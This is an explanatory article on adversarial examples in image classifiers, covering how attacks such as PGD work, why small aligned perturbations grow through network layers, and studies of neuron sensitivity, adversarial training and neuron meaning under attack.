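# What happens to neurons when a deep network is fooled, and what it shows about how networks fail

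## What would it mean for a network to fail from the inside?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the function gives useful outputs on a collection of examples. Its computing units, called neurons, sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a small filter slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a map of numbers, called a channel. Researchers often count the whole channel as one neuron, as *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron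 Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does.

The last layer of a classifier holds one score, called a logit, for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that serve as a measure of confidence.

A classifier that labels nearly all of its test photographs correctly can still give a confident wrong answer when someone alters a photograph too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the network errs while the true class stays the same. The unaltered input is its clean twin. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In every network they studied, they found a misclassified near-copy of each image they tried. They altered randomly chosen images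 until AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. Simpler classifiers had failed in similar ways before. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004, when several groups showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than perturbations designed to fool the network. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with designed perturbations that had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, and any explanation of these failures has to account for that difference.

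### How an attack finds the right change

Write F for the classifier, x for the clean image and y for its true class. An adversarial example x′ satisfies

F(x′) ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

The double bars stand for a measure of size, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. A common measure is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, the attack may change every pixel at once, provided no value changes by more than ε. The formula doesn't guarantee that y is still the true class of x′, so the definition depends on researchers choosing ε small enough that a person would give both images the same label.

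Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Much later work fixes the budget instead and looks for the most damaging change within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pose this as a maximisation problem: among all allowed perturbations, find the one with the highest loss, where the loss is the number that training drives down and that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct one. Their main tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

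xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. PGD uses only the sign of that rate, so it moves each pixel by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

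PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points, even though the loss of a deep network is a very uneven function of the image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points near each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. PGD also hardly ever fails against an undefended network. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) attacked a network that was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD succeeded on 99.9% of the images with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value.

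### An explanation that never looks inside

The best-known account of why such small changes work treats the network as little more than a weighted sum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear model, whose score for an input x is w·x, each input value times its weight, all added up. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under a max-norm budget the most effective choice is η = ε·sign(w), which raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Every term then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

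ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs and weights with an average magnitude of 0.1, and an attacker can change each input by 0.01. Each change shifts the score by 0.001 on average, so if all the changes push in the same direction, the score shifts by 1.0. The answer flips if the clean input was on the correct side of the dividing line by less than that. If the changes are the same size but have random signs, about half push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is then 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03, if all the weights have magnitude 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore move the score about thirty times as far with changes of the same size, and random noise will practically never match the aligned pattern.

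Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label of an input with d dimensions. This holds even for nonlinear classifiers, as long as the decision boundary (the surface on which two classes tie) does not curve too sharply, and their measurements on deep image networks fitted the estimate well. The factor grows with the size of the image, and is near 400 for a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, which has 154,587 input values.

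Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be fooled by attacks designed for linear models. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. The fast gradient sign method is exact only for a linear model, yet by changing each pixel by at most 0.25, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the researchers moved an image along the attack direction, the logits rose and fell in nearly straight segments.

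Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing. They point out that the shift w·η grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. The change per pixel needed to fool it was about the same in both. They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. In one class the right half of the picture is black, in the other it is white, and in both the left half is random noise. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so changing its answer requires visibly repainting the right half. They argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They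 Are Features* (2019) adds that some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

These objections weaken the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, but not the comparison with random noise. An aligned perturbation still has a far larger effect than a random one of the same size, including on the digits Tanay and Griffin used.

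### Why changed activations prove nothing by themselves

So far the explanation has concerned only the network's inputs and outputs. The internal hypothesis is that the error reflects abnormal activity between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws a similar but broader distinction between ways of studying networks. Behavioural work treats the network as a black box and uses pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic work examines activations and weights.

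Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, considered two rival hypotheses. The first is that the internal representation of an attacked image still matches the objects and parts in the picture but does not separate the classes well enough, so the network picks the wrong class. The second, which they favored, is that the match itself breaks down, and neurons that normally pick out a bird's head or a wheel no longer do so.

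Such a claim is harder to test than it looks, because an attack can't change a classifier's prediction without changing some activations in every layer. A trained classifier in ordinary use is deterministic, so the activations in one layer fully determine those in the next. If an attacked image and the original produced identical activations throughout some layer, everything above that layer would also be identical, including the logits, and the predictions could not differ. (If some connections skip layers, "layer" here has to mean a complete cross-section of the network that every signal passes through.) As Suri and Evans put it, changes in the output "must stem from internal outputs of the model itself".

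A researcher who finds that activations change under attack has therefore only confirmed what had to be true. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the twenty most active features for an input can change substantially under attack, but it also cautions that the model's behaviour may have changed as well, so only a robust model should be expected to keep its dominant features.

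Experiments to find causes can have the same problem. Copying all the activations of one layer from the clean run into the attacked run necessarily restores the original answer. The experiment is informative only when restoring a small part of the layer is enough, or when it matters which part is restored.

A wrong output does not determine how large the change inside the network must be, or what form it must take. The inside could in principle stay almost the same until close to the output. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reports that under ordinary attacks, the deep features of an attacked image retain much high-level information about the original, and attributes this to such attacks targeting only the final scores. Anyone who holds the internal hypothesis must therefore claim more than that the inside of the network changes, and the literature contains several candidates for that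 further claim.

### Four things "abnormal" can mean

In the weakest sense, a network fails from the inside when an attacked image produces different activations from the clean version of the same image. Zhang and colleagues measure this as neuron sensitivity, the average change in a neuron's activation over many pairs of clean and attacked images. Some difference is certain, so this reading is informative only if it predicts that an attack changes activations more than random noise of the same size would, or that it changes the activations of a particular few neurons. The comparison with random noise is necessary, though easy to omit. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) found that random and adversarial noise both caused deviations in the intermediate layers of VGG-16, an image classifier.

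A stronger claim is that the activations are unlike those of any natural input. If so, an observer should be able to detect an attack without seeing the original image or knowing the correct label. Testing this means comparing the activations with those of natural images, including images of the class the network wrongly chose. Suppose a network labels an attacked image of a panda as a monkey. Its activations will probably look strange for a panda, but they may look ordinary for a monkey, in which case the stronger claim doesn't hold for that image.

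Early evidence on this claim is mixed. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a test that takes an input's activations at each layer, finds the training images with the most similar activations, and collects their labels. In the lower layers, attacked images had neighbours from more classes than legitimate images did, a sign of ambiguity. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) presents an attack that makes one image's activations imitate those of an unrelated image. The network gave the altered image the second image's label in 95 of 100 trials, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 out of 255. In the researchers' tests, the imitations passed as ordinary members of their new neighbourhood, while attacks aimed only at the label looked less natural. An attack can therefore succeed while keeping activations within their natural range,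 even if many do not.

"Abnormal" can also mean that a neuron fires when the thing it normally responds to is absent. Dong and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to birds' heads in real photographs. Under attack, it fired for pictures of many kinds of objects, most of which the network had been made to classify as birds, and did not fire for attacked pictures that did contain a bird. If failure is abnormal in this sense, a neuron's activation should not match the content of the picture. Testing this requires comparing the activation with the same neuron's behaviour on natural images, especially those of the class the network wrongly chose. In this case, that means measuring how strongly the neuron fires for a real bird, and also checking whether random noise of the same size as the attack ever makes it fire.

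This reading also assumes that the neuron had a settled meaning to lose, which it may not have had. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most excited a single neuron with those that most excited a random mixture of neurons, and the two sets looked equally coherent. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that individual neurons frequently represent several concepts. This would be expected under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) connects the resulting overlap to adversarial examples. Even when a person can see nothing that would make a neuron fire, the neuron may be responding to a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the class in natural data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

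Finally, a fooled network may reach its prediction by a different route. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define an input's datapath as the smallest set of neurons, with their connections, that is enough to keep the network's prediction. They expected the datapath of a panda image altered to be classified as a monkey to begin like that of the clean image, diverge from it at some layer, and later merge with the datapaths of natural monkey images. Testing this requires the clean image, natural images of the wrong class, and some idea of how much datapaths vary when nothing is wrong. Neurons often have similar roles, so more than one minimal set can preserve a prediction, and two datapaths may differ only because the procedure picked different but interchangeable neurons. Cao and colleagues reduced this arbitrariness by favouring datapaths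 that share the same channels.

Sabour and colleagues used a simpler measure of an image's route through the network, the share of active neurons that an attacked image has in common with its clean twin. For attacks aimed at the label, the share was 94% in the first convolutional layer and 39% in a layer close to the output. The low figure is weak evidence of anything abnormal, because almost any image that the network classifies as "monkey" will activate much the same neurons as a picture of a monkey in the layers just below the logits. Divergence in the early layers would be stronger evidence if the attacked image resembled neither its clean twin nor the class it ends up in.

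### How both accounts can be true

The input-level account from Goodfellow and colleagues explains why small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect, while the internal hypothesis concerns what the network computes as a result. The two connect directly in the first layer, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of pixel values, so the arithmetic of the worked example applies to it just as it does to a whole linear classifier. A deeper neuron may also respond roughly linearly to small pixel changes. An aligned perturbation could then raise the bird-head neuron to the level it usually reaches for a real bird, and the later layers would process that activation as usual. In that case, the neuron would misfire because of the same sum of small pushes that Goodfellow and colleagues describe.

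The linear account does not fully explain some internal changes. Sabour and colleagues repeated their imitation attack using a linear approximation of the network around the starting image. The attack on the real network closed at least half the distance to the imitated image's activations in most of the layers they tested, while the attack computed from the linear approximation never closed more than about a fifth. Some large internal changes therefore depend on how the layers work together, though the attack is unusual and the result does not show that ordinary label attacks also need nonlinearity.

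The two accounts suggest different patterns inside the network. If an attack is only many small, aligned pushes, the simplest guess is that the disturbance spreads thinly over many neurons, each of which stays within its usual range. If something instead goes wrong in particular places, the disturbance should concentrate there, and repairing those places should correct the network's answer.

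## How does a tiny change grow through the layers, and which neurons carry it?

Researchers run a network on a clean image and on its adversarial version, then subtract one set of activations from the other at each layer to see whether the attack disturbs many neurons a little or a few neurons a lot. The difference is tiny in the pixels, but near the output it can be larger than the clean activations.

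### What one layer can do to a difference

Write δₗ for the difference between the two runs after layer l, and Wₗ for that layer's weights arranged as a matrix. The constant that each neuron adds cancels in the subtraction. The step that replaces negative totals with zero, called ReLU, can bring two numbers closer together but can't push them apart. Only the matrix can enlarge the difference, so

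‖δₗ‖ ≤ ‖Wₗ‖ · ‖δₗ₋₁‖

Here ‖δₗ‖ is the ordinary length of the difference, and ‖Wₗ‖ is the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Applying the inequality at every layer shows that the network can stretch a difference by at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these norms for AlexNet. They range from 2.75 to 11 in the five convolutional layers and from 3.12 to 4 in the last three layers. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the pooling and normalisation steps. The researchers cautioned that a large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one guarantees that a small input change can't alter the output much.

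The product is usually far larger than the real stretch. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a calculated bound of 2,510 for AlexNet up to its last convolutional layer, while the largest stretch among the sampled inputs was 0.00732. For GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier, the figures were 9.67 × 10¹² and 0.0484. Sampling can miss the worst case, but the bound is also loose, because a network reaches the full product only if the difference leaving each layer points exactly in the direction the next layer stretches most and no ReLU removes any of it.

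The same caution applies to judging a single layer by its norm. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats a layer with a norm above 1 as amplifying a perturbation and one with a norm below 1 as shrinking it. Only the second claim follows from the inequality, because a layer with a norm of 10 may still shrink most of the differences that reach it. Actual growth has to be measured, which the paper does with a score based on the average change in a layer's activations relative to their size on the clean input.

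### Why noise fades and an attack does not

Suppose a layer has 100 inputs. It stretches one direction by a factor of 5 and halves everything at right angles to that direction. A perturbation of length 1 along the stretched direction comes out with length 5. Random noise of length 1 has only about a hundredth of its squared length in that direction, so it typically comes out with length

√(0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.7

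Now suppose the layer doubles the length of the clean activations. Relative to the clean activations, the noise drops from 10% to about 3.5%, while the aligned perturbation grows from 10% to 25%.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, derived the general rule for a matrix M with input x. If the noise has a typical squared size of ‖x‖² in each coordinate, its expected squared size after the matrix, relative to the squared size of the signal, is

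‖M‖F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖²

where ‖M‖F² adds up the squared stretches over all directions. Noise spreads evenly over those directions, so it does little damage when the matrix stretches its usual inputs much more than it stretches an average direction. The researchers tested this on VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time, with a length equal to 10% of that input, and the relative error fell rapidly in the layers above.

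An attack searches for the directions that noise mostly misses. For a very small change, a ReLU network behaves like a single matrix, the product of all its weight matrices with the inactive neurons set to zero. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, compare an iterative attack to the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each step passes the perturbation forward through the matrix and a gradient back. Their proof covers attacks that maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, which is not quite the loss that PGD usually maximises. In their experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the most stretched directions, and adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, reduced the stretching.

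This extends the linear account of adversarial examples to many layers. The perturbation can grow even if every layer works as it does on ordinary images, because the attack changes the image in a direction that successive layers amplify.

### What happens in real networks

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) called this growth the "error amplification effect" in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained a denoising network to restore the clean pixels of attacked images before passing them to a classifier, Inception v3. On attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, the denoiser cut the pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. Over 30 images, the researchers measured the remaining error at each layer as a share of the clean activations. This error grew through the network and ended close to the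 level that the attack caused without denoising.

They then trained a denoiser to restore the logits instead of the pixels. Its output had more pixel error than the attacked images, yet accuracy rose to 69.2% and the error at the final layer was close to that caused by random noise. Total pixel error was therefore a poor guide to what happened in the higher layers.

Zhang and colleagues measured the growth in each neuron (here, each channel). Their formula for neuron sensitivity is

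σ(m) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Fₘ(xᵢ) − Fₘ(xᵢ′)‖₁ / dim(Fₘ)

Fₘ(xᵢ) is the map of numbers that neuron m outputs for clean image i, and xᵢ′ is the attacked version of that image. The bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up absolute values, dim(Fₘ) is the number of positions in the map, and N is the number of image pairs. Sensitivity is therefore the average change per position. Activations are much larger in some layers than in others, so to compare layers the researchers also defined a sensitivity ratio, which divides by the size of the clean map:

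σ_ratio(m) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Fₘ(xᵢ) − Fₘ(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖Fₘ(xᵢ)‖₁

At a ratio of 1, the total change is as large as the clean activation.

The researchers attacked two versions of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, and the other was adversarially trained on an equal mix of clean images and PGD examples. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255, the average ratios in the last four convolutional layers were as follows.

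| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| conv11 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| conv12 | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| conv13 | 1.48 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy under attack | 20.6% | 72.2% |

In the ordinary network, the ratio of the change to the clean activation rises layer by layer, reaching about one and a half by conv13. In the adversarially trained network, the activations change far less, and the ratio falls again in the last convolutional layer. This comes with lower accuracy on clean images, 85.1% against the ordinary network's 91.1%.

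Some of this gap is unavoidable, because activations have to change when the prediction does, and the attack changed most of the ordinary network's predictions. Comparing the networks at more similar error rates is fairer. With a budget of 8, the adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped to 37.2% and its conv13 ratio was 0.66. That is less than half the ordinary network's ratio of 1.48 at 20.6% accuracy, so fewer errors probably don't explain the whole gap. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which describes the same growth in another classifier, ResNet-50, warns that differently trained networks are hard to compare reliably in this way.

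The ratios in the two networks also respond differently to stronger attacks. As the budget went from 1 to 8, the conv13 ratio rose only from 1.08 to 1.88 in the ordinary network. In the adversarially trained network, it rose from 0.11 to 0.66, nearly in proportion to the budget. Zhang and colleagues took the flattening in the ordinary network as a sign that its intermediate layers remove noise. The flattening may also be due to saturation, with a larger budget changing little once an attack has moved the activations into the range of another class.

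The ratio jumped at every ReLU, for example from 1.09 to 20.60 at the twelfth layer, but this does not show that ReLU layers cause the amplification, as they concluded. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, but it can raise the ratio by shrinking the clean activation that the ratio divides by. Suppose a neuron outputs −2 and 0.1 at two positions for the clean image, and −1 and 0.5 under attack. In absolute size, the changes add up to 1.4 and the clean values to 2.1, which gives a ratio of 0.67. After the ReLU, the change is only 0.4, but the clean total is 0.1, so the ratio is 4. A few neurons that are barely active on the clean image can raise a whole layer's average in this way, so the figures taken before the ReLU are more reliable.

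### Noise leaves a different trace

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with Gaussian noise. In the ordinary network, the ratio peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose through the remaining layers. They suggest that the early layers, which pick up fine detail, are especially sensitive to this kind of noise.

The later rise need not contradict the rapid fading that Arora and colleagues found, because the two experiments used noise differently. Arora and colleagues added a fixed, modest amount of noise inside the network. Zhang and colleagues used a standard collection of noisy images at five severities, which cut the ordinary network's accuracy to between 82.7% and 39.9%. Noise strong enough to change the prediction must also change the late activations. Growth towards the output is therefore not unique to attacks, and a fair comparison needs noise of the same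 size as the attack.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* compares each adversarial perturbation with noise of the same mean and standard deviation, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At each layer, the researchers drew a heatmap of the image regions that mattered most to the network and compared it with the heatmap for the clean image. Attacks shifted the heatmaps more than noise did, and the shift was generally larger in deeper layers. The growth was not smooth, with the largest shifts at the first convolution of the fourth and fifth blocks. However, the attack was also designed to activate chosen neurons, so it may disturb the network's internal layers more than an attack that targets only the label.

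The researchers counted a layer as compromised if its heatmap shifted by more than the median shift under matched noise. By that standard, some adversarial examples fooled the network while compromising few or no layers, so an attack can evidently succeed without disturbing these heatmaps more than noise does.

### The neurons that change most

In the layers that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the most sensitive tenth of neurons were much more sensitive than the rest. The disturbance is therefore uneven, though the other neurons change too. Adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of all these neurons.

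The researchers tested whether different attacks use the same neurons by running attacks towards ten wrong classes and listing the most sensitive neurons for each. The lists overlapped heavily in the early layers and diverged in the late ones, both in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The researchers argue that attacks with different targets exploit the same weaknesses in the layers that detect edges and textures, but different ones in the layers that deal with whole classes.

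The late divergence is expected because raising the score for "truck" requires different neurons from raising the score for "cat". The early overlap is more interesting, but it could be an artifact of how sensitivity is measured. Sensitivity measures absolute change, so a channel with large activations on all images can rank high whatever class the attack targets. Repeating the comparison with the sensitivity ratio would help show whether this explains the overlap.

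A neuron that changes a lot may still have little effect on the answer. In the layer just below the logits, a neuron's direct contribution to the wrong class is easy to calculate:

φ(m) = activation of neuron m under attack × its weight to the wrong class's logit

Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons in that layer by sensitivity and again by contribution. They compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a mean of 0.428. On ImageNet, it exceeded 0.40 for more than half of the 200 classes.

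They conclude that sensitive neurons contribute most to the misclassification, but the correlation is too weak to support that. Its square is about 0.18, so a neuron's rank by sensitivity accounts for only about 18% of the variation in its rank by contribution. The calculation also counts everything a neuron contributes under attack, including what it already contributed on the clean image. A neuron with large activations will often score high on both measures, so some of the correlation may only reflect activation size.

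The researchers also compared the top 20 neurons on each list, using a similarity score based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one list into the other. The mean score was 0.554. But under their printed formula, two lists of equal length score at least 0.5 even if they share no neurons, and one class scored 0.46, below that minimum. This second measure therefore adds little to the first.

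### Damping and stabilising them

If these neurons only carried the attack, reducing their outputs should make the network more robust without otherwise harming its performance. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ordinary VGG-16 by multiplying the outputs of the 10% most sensitive neurons by a factor β. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of neurons chosen at random from the rest, averaging the results over three draws.

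At β = 0.95, both versions classified clean images about equally well, but the one with damped sensitive neurons did better under attack. As β fell further, that version's accuracy on clean images dropped quickly, and it collapsed at about 0.7, where the comparison network could still classify images. Once that version could no longer recognise clean images, it also lost its advantage under attack.

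The sensitive neurons evidently carry much of the information the network uses on ordinary images. The test does not show that changes in these neurons cause the error, because damping reduces a neuron's whole output, including the part present before the attack. Activation patching, which copies activations from the clean run into the attacked one, is a more direct test of cause.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to keep the sensitive neurons stable and leave their outputs otherwise intact. They added a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

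L = L_adv + λ · L_sns

L_sns adds up the changes in the selected neurons between each clean image and its attacked version, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty covered the top 10% of neurons in each layer from conv8 to conv13. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8 from 37.4% to 39.6%, and clean accuracy from 85.1% to 86.0%.

Penalising every neuron gave 37.9% accuracy under the same attack, and penalising a random 10% gave 35.5%. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but choosing well adds about two percentage points, and most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 11.4% to 13.0%.

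The stabilised network also shows that robustness doesn't require low sensitivity in the early layers. The researchers kept those layers fixed while they trained conv8 to conv13. Neurons in the early layers stayed highly sensitive, yet the network did slightly better under attack than one with adversarial training alone. The later layers had apparently learned to suppress much of the disturbance.

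### Where the growth happens in other networks

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps between stages where a difference grows most. They calculated the average squared difference between the clean and altered activations at each stage and divided it by the figure for the stage before. For each step, they set a limit three standard deviations above the average growth produced by crops, mirror images and random noise. They did this for 12 combinations of network and dataset, covering two ResNets and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

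On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The figure was 99.9% for PGD but about 76% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, so roughly a quarter of the Carlini–Wagner examples showed no unusual growth at any step. Of the three references, random noise is the most similar to an attack, because crops and mirror images rearrange the whole picture. When the threshold was set on noise alone, a score combining the largest growth with a test of the output flagged 79.8% of attacked images and 5.0% of noisy ones.

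They also found that the largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth on average, which is the basis for their title. That figure makes the growth look more concentrated than it is, because they add growth factors that should be multiplied. Suppose a difference doubles at each of five steps and grows twentyfold at a sixth. The factors add up to 30, so the sixth step seems to account for two-thirds of the growth. But the five doublings together enlarge the difference 32 times, more than the sixth step does.

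The largest step came at different places in different networks, so no single layer is the weak point in all of them. In all four CIFAR-10 networks, it was most often the last step, from the final hidden layer to the logits. For CIFAR-100, and for the ResNets on ImageNet, it was the step into the last convolutional stage. In the two ImageNet VGG networks, it was the first stage after the pixels. The CIFAR-10 result fits the view that an oversensitive output is a large part of the problem, while the other results suggest growth in earlier layers.

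Vision transformers show a related pattern. These networks cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and update the lists layer by layer. An extra list, the class token, collects information for the final prediction. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 pairs of clean and attacked images in a 12-layer model. Each pair's class tokens stayed very similar in the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six, and diverged sharply in the last three.

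The change was also uneven within each layer. The blocks that process each patch separately began to diverge from the clean version in the middle layers, and the attention blocks, which mix information between patches, diverged most in the late layers. Each block adds its output to a running total, which stayed closer to its clean version.

The researchers also listed the neurons with the most influence on the output in each run, estimating influence as activation times gradient. Among the top 2%, the share that was important only under attack reached 30% to 40% in the middle layers and 60% to 70% in the late ones, before falling steeply at the end.

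Their attack was designed to make the final representation match that of an unrelated image, so a sharp divergence from the clean image in the late layers is expected. The slow growth through the middle layers is more informative. However, they did not compare these figures with the effect of random noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* compares clean, attacked and noisy images layer by layer in a vision transformer, but only in exploratory plots.

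*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) complicates the link between robustness and internal stability. It compares an ordinary vision transformer with one tuned to cope with blurred images. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to measure how similar each image's features were before and after blurring. The similarities had almost the same distribution in both models, although the tuned one was more robust. It may therefore have improved by using much the same features differently. This does not overturn the finding that adversarially trained networks change less inside, because blur is a milder test than an attack, which targets the directions that a network stretches most.

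## Do neurons keep their meaning, and where does the prediction turn?

The size of a change inside a network does not show what the change means. Under attack, a neuron that normally fires for birds' heads could stop firing for a bird or start firing for a truck. It could also keep responding to birds as before while other neurons change the prediction. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the images that activate a neuron with and without an attack. They also try to isolate the small part of a network that produces a given prediction, and look for the layer where an attacked image starts to follow a different path from the original.

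### What excites a neuron under attack

Dong and colleagues made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, aimed at the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probability. They designed each of the 500,000 perturbations to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, so that the results would depend less on any one network. None of the three classified more than 0.4% of the attacked images correctly.

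For each neuron, the researchers collected the 1% of images that activated it most, or 500 real photographs and 5,000 attacked ones. In a late layer of VGG-16, the real photographs for a given neuron often had an obvious theme. The attacked ones had nothing visible in common, but the network gave many of them the same label. The bird-head neuron, which fired for other objects and missed real birds, is in this layer.

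Examples like this are easy to cherry-pick, so the researchers also measured the pattern across neurons from all the convolutional layers. For each neuron, they listed the classes of the real photographs that excited it most. A content score compares this list with the true classes of the attacked images that excited the neuron most. A label score compares it with the attack's target classes for those same images. Each score equals 1 when the two lists contain the same classes in the same proportions. Related classes get partial credit based on their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so two kinds of cat count as a weak match, while a cat and a wolfhound count as almost no match.

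They also scored how specific each neuron's preference was. A neuron for birds scored 0.17 and one for yellow objects 0.05. Five volunteers judged 2,000 pairs of neurons by eye and agreed with this score 84% to 89% of the time. More specific neurons had lower content scores and higher label scores, so the neurons that seemed to have the clearest meanings followed the wrong label most closely.

Dong and colleagues conclude that these neurons never truly detected objects and respond only to patches that help separate the classes. Their data are also consistent with a milder interpretation, that a neuron may still be a good bird detector on natural photographs even if a designed perturbation can activate it, just as a smoke alarm still detects smoke even if steam can set it off.

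The trend is also partly to be expected, because the network can label an attacked truck "bird" only if neurons that support that label become active. This has to happen in the late layers, where the most specific neurons tend to be. A list of the top 1% also doesn't show how strongly a neuron fires. The lists would look the same whether its response to the truck was weaker than, equal to or stronger than its usual response to a bird.

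### How far the whole representation moves

Dong and colleagues next treated all the activations in the last convolutional layer as one point and measured distances between points. The ratio to the original class is

average distance from an attacked image to real images of its true class ÷ average distance between two real images of that class

The ratio to the target class is

average distance from an attacked image to real images of the target class ÷ average distance between real images of the true class and real images of the target class

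Clean images would average 1 on both ratios. The researchers calculated them for the original networks and again after a form of adversarial training.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To original class, ordinary network | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| To target class, ordinary network | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| To original class, after adversarial training | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| To target class, after adversarial training | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

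In the ordinary networks, attacked images therefore lie further from their true class than members of that class usually lie from each other, and closer to the target class than a clean image would. But the two ratios have different denominators, so a smaller ratio for the target class does not mean the image is closer to that class than to its true one.

If two images of the same class are typically 10 units apart and two images of different classes are 14 units apart, an attacked image in AlexNet would lie 10.7 units from its original class and 11.2 from the target class. It would still be slightly closer to its original class, even though AlexNet gives it the target label. In ResNet-18, the distances would be 13.4 and 10.6, so the image would be closer to the target class.

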